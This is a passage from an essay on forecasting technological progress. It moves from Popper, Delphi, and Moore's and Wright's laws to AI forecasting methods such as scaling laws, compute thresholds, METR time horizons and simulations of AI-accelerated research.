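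Predictions can therefore rest on what Helmer and Rescher called quasi-laws, generalisations that hold with exceptions. An example would be that governments which print money to pay for a war get inflation. A counterexample doesn't refute a quasi-law if someone can explain it, perhaps by pointing to strict rationing. Nobody can list all the exceptions in advance, so applying a quasi-law takes judgement, which Helmer and Rescher left to experts. They wanted experts scored on their records and compared with laymen, much as meteorologists measure forecasting skill.

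Helmer also helped to develop the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and revise their own. One of its first large trials, in 1964, had mixed results. The panel expected automatic language translators in the early 1970s and controlled fusion power in the mid-1980s. On a narrower question, the cost of American nuclear power, nuclear engineers' forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

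These failures show that an expert's loose laws may be wrong or biased, not that loose laws are useless. Helmer and Rescher's approach depends on scoring past forecasts, and forecasts of discoveries take decades to score. Cost records are easier to work with because a forecaster can use hindcasts, which test a method by using earlier data to predict later costs that are already known.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

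Gordon Moore, later the head of the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. He eventually put the interval at two years, or growth of about 40% a year. This pattern is called Moore's law, a name also used for any cost that falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Transistor growth may have been regular partly because the chip industry used the law as a target.

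Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published a different rule in 1936, under which the cost of making one unit falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If the percentage is 20, the thousandth aircraft costs 20% less to make than the five-hundredth.

The two laws often give the same forecast. Suppose total output doubles every two years, and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls by 10.6% every year, so Moore's law fits as well as Wright's. The forecasts differ only if the growth rate of total output changes. If a government buys enough to make total output double every year, Wright's law predicts that the cost will fall by 20% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 10.6%.

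Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Wright's law on 51 products and technologies. They forecast each year's change in cost from the change in cumulative output, and their formula for the size of the errors worked reasonably well. Wright's law and Moore's law performed about equally, because cumulative output in most industries grows along a smooth exponential curve. The test somewhat favored Wright's law, since the researchers assumed that the forecaster already knew future production.

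In Popper's terms, Wright's law gives a conditional prediction, which a government can use to predict what would happen if it bought more. This use requires that production cause the fall in cost. The causation may also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Other researchers have found technologies that improved considerably while hardly anyone was producing them.

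### How fast the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a forecast with a stated margin of error. They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + noise

The drift is the steady part of the change. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 9.5% a year. The noise is a random shock with typical size K. Each shock is permanent, so next year's progress starts from wherever this year's shock left the cost.

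To forecast, they took the average yearly change over the last m changes and extended it τ years ahead. The expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. Each adds K² to the squared error, so τ of them add τK². The second term comes from error in estimating the drift. An average of m noisy changes has a squared error of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the estimated drift by τ, so this error adds τ²K²/m.

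For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes up to 2013, when a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. The drift was −0.10 and K was 0.15. By 2030, 17 years later, the expected change in the logarithm of the price is −1.7, which brings the price to 15 cents per watt. The expected squared error is 0.0225 × (17 + 289/33), or 0.58. Its square root, 0.76, is the typical error in the logarithm, which corresponds to a factor of 2.1 in the price in either direction.

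Actual errors were larger than this formula implies, because a year of fast progress tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with one extra parameter, which roughly doubles the expected squared error at long ranges. The adjusted model gives the following forecasts in 2013 dollars per watt.

| Year | Central forecast | Range with a two-thirds chance | Chance that the price is above its 2013 level |
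|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.74 | 0.64–0.86 | 26% |
| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.31–0.80 | 14% |
| 2024 | 0.27 | 0.13–0.59 | 8% |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.05–0.42 | 5% |

The range widens every year, but the direction of change becomes more certain, because the drift adds up faster than the noise does.

Chinese factories were selling panels for about ten cents a watt in late 2024, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 dollars. The model correctly forecast that prices would fall, but they fell much faster than its central forecast of 27 cents implied. The actual price was still inside the model's 95% range, which runs from 6 cents to $1.28.

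### Testing the method on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcast on 53 technologies, including transistors, plastics, wind turbines, milk and beer. For each possible starting year, they used only the previous six years of prices to forecast every later year in the record. This gave 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less.

The errors grew with the forecast range about as the formula predicts. At the longest ranges, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but for forecasts up to 11 years ahead the difference could be chance. The test is a weaker check on the overall size of the errors, because the researchers chose the extra number that accounts for runs of good and bad years to match the errors they saw. When they instead averaged estimates from the separate technologies, the number was smaller and predicted errors that were too small.

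They also varied the length of the price record. If the pace of improvement drifted, old prices would make forecasts worse, as old observations did in the drift example for economic data. But errors kept falling as the record grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, by about as much as a constant pace would imply. Few records were long enough to test beyond 16. The pace therefore seems to be constant, although nobody has derived this from a theory of invention.

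This test checks whether forecasters know how large their errors will be, which is different from having skill. The natural reference for measuring skill is a forecast of no change, whose expected squared error is K²τ + drift² × τ². Comparing this with the formula above shows that the trend is the better forecast at any range if the drift is larger than K/√m. Runs of good and bad years raise this threshold by about a third. Here are five of Farmer and Lafond's series, using the whole of each record.

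| Series | Years of data | Drift | K | K/√m | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 0.24 | 0.039 | Trend |
| Solar panels | 34 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.026 | Trend |
| Aluminium | 40 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.013 | Trend |
| US corn | 34 | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.030 | No change |
| Crude oil | 23 | +0.01 | 0.07 | 0.015 | No change |

With only six years of data, the threshold for aluminium would rise to 0.036 and a forecast of no change would be more accurate, because slow progress takes many years of data to detect.

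In 2021 Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues compared such trends with expert judgement. They took forecasts for six energy technologies made in various past years and checked them against costs in 2019. The statistical models did better overall than the experts, but both underestimated progress in almost all six technologies. The researchers suggested that energy policies and market changes had altered the underlying pace of progress, a structural break that would affect even the statistical models.

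### Which technologies get into the record

Any test of this kind depends on which technologies have records. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. The cost of American nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year over the 20 years of data. Farmer and Lafond judged improvement from the complete records, but a forecaster partway through a record wouldn't have known which technologies would still be improving at its end. Leaving out the 13 probably made the method look somewhat better than it would have been in use.

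The researchers chose series mainly by availability, and 39 of the 53 are chemicals or metals. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Those series end just before the 1973 oil shock, which raised the cost of the raw material for plastics, so the data set misses what was probably the largest break in many of its curves.

Long series also supply a disproportionate share of the forecasts. A record of T years yields (T − 6) × (T − 5) ÷ 2 forecasts, so 79 years of American milk prices provide 2,701 of the 8,212, about a third, while the cost of sequencing a human genome provides 28. Farmer and Lafond found similar results when they gave each technology equal weight, and again when they removed half the technologies at random. These checks suggest that the results don't depend on long series such as milk, but they can't correct for technologies that nobody recorded.

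### Curves that broke

Genome sequencing is the clearest case of a discovery that broke a trend. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $7 million in October 2007. At that pace it would have cost about $1.3 million in October 2011, but it actually cost under $8,000. During 2008 the main laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, and the cost fell about twentyfold in a single year. Nothing in the previous six years had suggested that such a large drop was possible.

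But such machines had been on sale since 2005. An expert who knew of them could have predicted a sharp fall, though perhaps not its size. Helmer and Rescher wanted forecasters to use this kind of knowledge, which a trend line can't include.

Processor speed, by contrast, did not stay on its earlier trend. Intel's fastest desktop chips ran at 33 megahertz in 1990 and 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a rise of about 40% a year. At that pace they would have passed 3,000 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest reached only about 6. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage as transistors shrank, so faster chips ran too hot. The number of transistors per chip kept rising for years afterwards, and extrapolating that trend worked well over this period, while extrapolating speed gave a figure about 500 times too high.

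Farmer and Lafond mention a slower break in the cost of building coal-fired power stations, which fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. They argue that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. Their pooled errors support this for the typical technology. The error range is less reliable for a single technology, because it is based on that technology's past noise, which may include nothing comparable to a new method of production.

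### What survives of Popper's argument

Popper's claim about discoveries themselves holds up well, since none of the trend methods predicts what anyone will invent, or when. His conclusion about history is too strong if it covers every quantity that new knowledge affects. The price of solar panels in 2024 depended on thousands of improvements that nobody had yet made in 2013, but forecasters that year could still give a useful range for it.

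They could do this because the quantity already had a record and its definition didn't depend on how it was produced. A watt of solar capacity, for example, is the same whatever the panel is made of. It also helped that progress came from many small contributions, and that the forecast reached no further ahead than the record went back. The genome forecast failed when one new method outweighed everything before it.

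Forecasters have much less evidence about a quantity that doesn't exist yet, because there is no past series to extend. In 1985 someone with a chart of transistor prices could have projected roughly how cheap computing would be in 2005, but no chart could have shown how many people would use a search engine or a social network. The effects of a cheaper product on politics or daily life are even harder to forecast. They depend on what people think of doing with it, so MacIntyre's argument about the wheel applies fully to them.

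Popper also distinguished laws from trends, and the hindcasts don't undermine that distinction. A law holds whenever its conditions are met, while a trend is a historical fact that lasts only as long as the circumstances behind it. Farmer and Lafond showed that cost trends often last for decades and that forecasters can estimate how wrong they are likely to be, but they didn't find a law for predicting when a trend will end. AI forecasters extend the same kind of trends without such a law, and they disagree about whether new training methods continue those trends or break them.

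## What do AI forecasters use in place of equations, and has it stayed constant?

No equation calculates the state of AI development in one year from its state the year before. Forecasters use four substitutes, and each depends on something staying the same.

| Substitute | What it gives | What has to stay constant |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | An AI model's error, given its size, data and compute | The training method and the kind of data |
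| Compute threshold | The year when developers can afford enough compute for human-level AI | The threshold, and growth in spending, chips and algorithms |
| Trend line | A test score at a later date | The pace of improvement, and the test itself |
| Simulation of AI research | The pace of improvement as AI does more of the research | The formulas that link research effort to progress |

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

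### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along smooth curves as developers add parameters (weights), text or compute. For compute the curve was roughly

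loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

so ten times as much compute cut the loss by about 11%. The curve held over many orders of magnitude, and developers could estimate the loss of a large model from cheap runs with small ones. Kaplan's group also worked out how to spend extra compute. For each tenfold increase, they advised making the model about 5.4 times larger and training it on only 1.9 times as much text.

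In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and reached different advice, which was to increase both by about 3.2 times. Their fitted formula was

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

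DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a total loss of 1.99, of which 0.05 is avoidable loss from limited size and 0.25 is avoidable loss from limited text. Hoffmann's group used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a total loss of 1.94, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every test.

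Much of the difference between the two studies came from how the groups trained their models, not from any change in text or computers. Developers shrink the adjustments to a model's weights during a run, and Kaplan's group had not matched that schedule to the length of each run, which made extra text look less useful than it is. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, reported that the constants Hoffmann's group published did not fit the data in its own paper. The form of the law has lasted better than its numbers, which depend on choices that developers keep changing. In that respect scaling laws resemble the parameterisations in weather models more than the conservation of energy.

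Even an exact scaling law would predict only the loss. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* makes this point using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The page, from the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that anyone can extend the line for perplexity, but nobody knows in advance which value goes with which level of skill at chess.

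It is hard to predict a model's abilities from its loss, partly because many tasks take several steps. If a problem takes ten steps and any wrong step spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of these problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Steady improvement per step can therefore look like an ability that appears suddenly. When it appears depends on how many steps the task has and how much a lower loss improves each one, and forecasters don't know either number for most tasks that matter.

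### Compute thresholds

A compute-threshold model forecasts when developers will have enough compute for a system that can do everything a person can, without forecasting individual abilities. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published the best-known one in 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does and how much it would take to train a neural network of that capacity. She then allowed for better algorithms, growth in spending and cheaper chips. Because nobody knew the right threshold, she averaged several biological "anchors", the highest of which was all the computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution.

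Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, was in the 2050s. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, looked back at the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He puts the distance that the model had to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. The quantity that covers it is effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, then

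years needed = 12 ÷ log₁₀(g)

| Annual growth in effective compute | Growth factor | Years needed | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| With algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13.1 | 2033 |
| With all inputs corrected | 10.7 | 11.7 | 2032 |

Cotra's published median was later than the date in the first row, partly because some of her thresholds were much higher, but the comparison between the rows is what matters here. She expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch later estimated about 200% a year, or a factor of three, for 2020 to 2025. Her forecasts for spending and chip prices were close. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, the resulting date was 2030.

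Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She wrote that she spent less time on this input than on any other. She assumed slower progress for a transformative system, because researchers could not optimise directly for a task that nobody had yet achieved. Later work found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

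The thresholds drew most of the criticism but affected the date much less than the error in algorithmic progress did. At a growth factor of 3.6, a threshold ten times higher delays the date by 1.8 years, while that error accounts for more than eight years of the difference in the table. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who had expected faster algorithmic progress, pointed out that Cotra's model treated the main growth rates as single fixed values. If she had used a range for each, the model would have given more weight to early dates.

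The growth rate of effective compute was roughly steady, as Crox had assumed, so this was not a structural break. But her estimate of the rate was too low from the start, and an error in a growth rate adds to the forecast error every year. A forecaster can correct such an error after a few years of data, and she did.

### METR's time horizons

Trend lines need no theory of how compute becomes ability. The most widely used comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also has skilled people do the tasks, where it can, to find out how long they take. For each AI model it then fits a curve, which METR (2026) describes and which can be written as

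chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and h and β are fitted to the model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how fast the chance of success declines on longer tasks. With an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, a model has a 70% chance on a three-hour task and an 80% chance on a task of about 70 minutes.

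A model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work alone for 12 hours, and it can't necessarily do any 12-hour job. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire with little background could do in two hours. The 50% success rate is an average, and results vary a good deal between tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed every time on another third.

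In January 2026 METR replaced some of the tasks in its test and added others, and METR (2026) published doubling times for the horizon on both versions.

| AI models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The table helps to separate a change in AI from a change in the test. Within the old-task column, the test is the same in every row, so the fall from 196 to 109 days suggests that AI development itself sped up. Within the bottom row the period is the same, so the fall from 109 to 89 days comes mainly from the new tasks, although the two columns also cover somewhat different sets of models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which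 steepened the line. (The top figure for the new tasks reuses old measurements of the three earliest models.)

These rates give very different forecasts within a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 346 days later. The forecast for that date is

horizon = 60 minutes × 2^(346 ÷ doubling time)

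| Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.4 hours |
| 109 days | 9 hours |
| 89 days | 15 hours |

METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The fast trend was much closer to this than the slow one, but nobody could have used it in February 2025, because METR fitted it to models released over the following months. A forecaster at the time had only the slower trend, a doubling about every seven months, which METR published that March. The 60-minute figure also predates a correction METR made in March 2026, while the 12-hour figure includes it.

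A fairer test of the January table starts from its last model, Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Opus 4.6 was released 73 days later. By then, doubling every 89 days would have raised the horizon to 9.4 hours, and doubling every 196 days would have raised it to 6.9 hours. METR measured 12 hours, which is above both. But when METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that it has published, the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the slower forecast. Most of the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks, on which Opus 4.6 succeeded almost every time and Opus 4.5 had often failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Results on a few tasks can therefore change which trend seems to have held.

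### How much of the trend comes from the test

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting software. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less, although no AI model had changed. The 89-day doubling time predates the correction, so it is probably a few days too short.

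The curve can also give a model a lower horizon when it succeeds more often. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people a few minutes, and the formula can only fit such failures with a shallow slope. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now fall more steeply. Other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%.

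The test has few long tasks. Of the 228 in the new version, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only 5 of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. METR believes that four in five such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, where the original test had just 14 tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also criticises the human timings, which came from a small sample of METR's peers. In METR (2026), a lead author on the original time-horizon work agrees that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

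The unit may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

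METR's numbers fit this finding. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling roughly every 80 days. From there to Opus 4.5, beyond the easy stretch of the test, it doubled about every 113 days. The easy stretch may therefore explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024, but it can't explain all of it, because the later pace is still much faster than one doubling every 196 days.

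By spring 2026, the test was running out of sufficiently long tasks. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

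Results on the open-ended tasks differed from those on the older ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR had AI models design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some abilities still improved exponentially. The trend may therefore describe work that a computer can check, which is also the kind of work developers can most easily train models to do.

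### Epoch's index and the speed-up at Anthropic

Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, rather than measuring tasks in hours. GPT-4 scored about 126 on it in March 2023. Epoch AI's analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies about 8 points a year earlier. METR and Epoch both found a speed-up in 2024 using different tasks and statistics, so a fault in either measure is a less likely explanation.

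The index then rose steadily, with the best score going from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. At least among public models, the pace has clearly changed once since 2019 and has stayed about the same after that.

In November 2026, new evidence complicated this account. Anthropic had let METR investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, using AECI, an internal version of the index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

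Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos. That reading no longer fits once the internal models are included. So a trend line through public releases can look constant for months after the underlying pace has changed.

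Outsiders can't check most of the argument because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also states that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate covers only one company and one index over a single year.

Data on everyday research work suggest a lower level of ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of the company's research tasks that AI agents completed without help.

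| Human work required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve through the two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months. This estimate is rough because each curve has only two points and both horizons fall near or below the shortest tasks in the table. OpenAI's researchers may also have given agents different kinds of work as the agents improved. Still, two hours is far below the horizons METR was measuring in the spring.

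AI agents' success depends on the kind of work as much as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, concludes from such data that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. This is only four months of data from one company, but it is a reason to doubt that one doubling time applies to all kinds of work.

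### Simulations of AI research

A constant trend is hard to justify if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Forecasters try to include this feedback in simulation models. The best known is behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. One version of its timelines model extends METR's trend to a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the coding work of a leading AI company's best engineer faster and more cheaply. Its inputs are the current horizon, the current doubling time, the horizon such a coder would require, and a rule for how much AI speeds up research. The program runs the calculation thousands of times, drawing each value from a range, to produce a spread of dates. Another version estimates when AI will master a benchmark of research engineering, then adds time for skills the benchmark leaves out, such as working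 in very large codebases.

A further input in the first version has an unusually large effect. The modellers gave substantial weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the current doubling takes T months, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

This never exceeds 10 × T, however large n becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. The next table uses a doubling time of 4.5 months and a target of 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work.

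| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time at a constant rate | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 26.1 | 117 months | 42 months |

In a June 2025 critique, the blogger titotal, who has a background in physics, objected that when each doubling takes less time than the last, a starting horizon 900 times lower delays the result by only five months. The date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and METR's measurements do little to constrain it. titotal also argued that the assumed speed-ups from AI did not match past progress when projected backwards, and that several quite different curves fitted the few data points equally well.

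The modellers' reasons for the shape were mainly conceptual. A person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so going from one year to two may require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. An AI that can do any task a person can, however long, would also have no finite horizon, so the growth has to steepen at some point. These are reasonable arguments that the curve will bend upwards, but they don't show that the bend has begun, or that each doubling takes 10% less time. METR's original 2025 analysis compared an exponential with a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a finite date, and the exponential fitted much better.

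METR's findings at Anthropic gave modellers a measured speed-up to work from. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the doubled pace and estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Training compute also drives progress and is still growing at its old rate, so algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

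Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, and gives the two equal weight:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute has not grown faster than before, a pace 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

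That agreement is weaker support than it looks. The employees' figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and in a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. The equal weighting of labour and compute is also an assumption. A threefold pace would need about 5 times as much labour if labour had a weight of 0.7 and compute 0.3, and about 39 times as much if the weights were reversed. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain.

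The simulation matters for future progress because better AI would make researchers faster still. Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also moved to shorter timelines after METR's report. These models assume that the pace of progress changes according to fixed rules, much as a weather model does for the wind. But forecasters chose the rules for AI research by judgement and can test them against only about a year of noticeable feedback.

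### Would a new paradigm break the trends?

A paradigm is the main method developers are using to make gains. Until 2024 that was mostly larger pre-training runs on text. Since then it has increasingly been reinforcement learning, which has a model practise problems and rewards correct answers, together with letting the model reason longer before it answers. The trends sped up at about the same time.

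Alexander thinks the trends continue through such changes in method. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes a series of discoveries, including deep learning around 2010, the transformer (the network design behind language models) in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. He argues that each let scaling continue where the previous method would have run out. In his account, developers have little reason to risk a new method while the old one still works. If it stops working, he expects them to try ideas that researchers already have, and progress to resume from where it left off at about the same rate. He therefore recommends that even people who think language models will never reach human-level ability extrapolate the trends.

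The price trends of solar panels and transistors support this argument somewhat, since both continued through many changes of method. But processor speed stopped rising even though many researchers were looking for alternatives. Airspeed records, Alexander's own example, also levelled off, because nobody was willing to pay for a faster type of engine. A trend continues through a change of method only if a successor exists and somebody funds it. AI companies currently have enormous sums to spend on finding a successor.

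For people who admit that they don't understand the process, Alexander proposes a default known as Lindy's Law, under which a trend is likely to last about as long again as it has already lasted. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* dates the current era of scaling from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. In the version he uses, the chance that a trend of age A ends within t years is

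t ÷ (t + A)

For the next two years, that gives 2 ÷ 9, or 22%. He applies the same rule to new paradigms. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25% chance of something equally important within three years.

The result depends on which trend is being dated. Alexander tells forecasters to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and he identifies a kink in METR's time horizons around 2024. By late 2026 that kink was less than three years old, so his rule gives about even odds that the rate will change again before 2030. The rule doesn't indicate whether the rate would rise or fall. It may be a sound default for predicting whether AI will keep improving, but it gives little support for any particular doubling time.

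Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects the change to be a slowdown. He argues that reinforcement learning needs enormous increases in compute to produce gains like those from earlier scaling, and that much of its benefit comes from letting models think for longer, which costs money every time somebody uses them. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he predicted appreciable slowing from 2027. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives a related reason. Developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small part of their compute, but once it takes a sizeable share, it can grow only as fast as their total compute. The post therefore predicted that horizons, which were growing about tenfold a year, would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, which could happen without any method failing. METR's evidence from Anthropic so far points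 the other way, but it covers only one company, and Ord's forecast starts in 2027.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, though another kind of deep learning may get there. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects that deep learning will have to be combined with something else. If either is right, scores on today's tests could keep rising for years without bringing human-level AI much closer. Alexander replies that even if AI needs a discovery as large as the transformer, his rule gives a one in four chance of finding it within three years. The rule puts no limit on what the new method might be, and MacIntyre's example of the wheel suggests that nobody can say much about that in advance.

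Yudkowsky thought the dates in Cotra's model were too late, and objected that a new paradigm would make its calculations irrelevant, probably before the 2050s. Alexander judges that Yudkowsky was right about the dates, but that no such paradigm has arrived and the scaling trends have mostly held. The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that a trend line that has been straight for years will often stay straight for another year or two, but says nobody knows which height on the line corresponds to an AI that could kill everyone.

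*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) raises a similar difficulty about ordinary work. Extrapolation can predict how fast AI improves at things it already does passably, but not when it will begin to do things it can't do at all. A widely read 2016 article on the important abilities of AI listed none of the ones that stood out by 2025, such as programming, mathematics or answering questions. A forecaster who accurately extended the trends of 2016 would have missed these abilities because there were no measurements of them yet.

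Erdil proposes a new compute threshold instead. A human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so 10²⁴ operations should be enough to train an equally able system, given algorithms as good as the brain's. Frontier models had passed that amount of compute about two years before he wrote, so what remains is to find the algorithms. Evolution used at most about 10⁴⁵ operations to find the brain's algorithms, and AI developers had used perhaps 10³⁰, the upper end of Erdil's range. If the total needed is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 15 powers of ten between those figures, and developers increase their total a thousandfold by 2030, they cover 3 of the 15, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for faults in the model, then argues that the true figure is significantly higher, since developers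 can make up for worse algorithms with more compute.

The calculation allows for abilities that no trend line includes, but its even spread across powers of ten is an assumption made for lack of better information. It also assumes that the search for better algorithms uses compute at a steady rate. If AI systems now do much of that search, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest, each attempt may take less compute and the odds may change within a year or two.

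## What changes when a forecast can alter what it forecasts?

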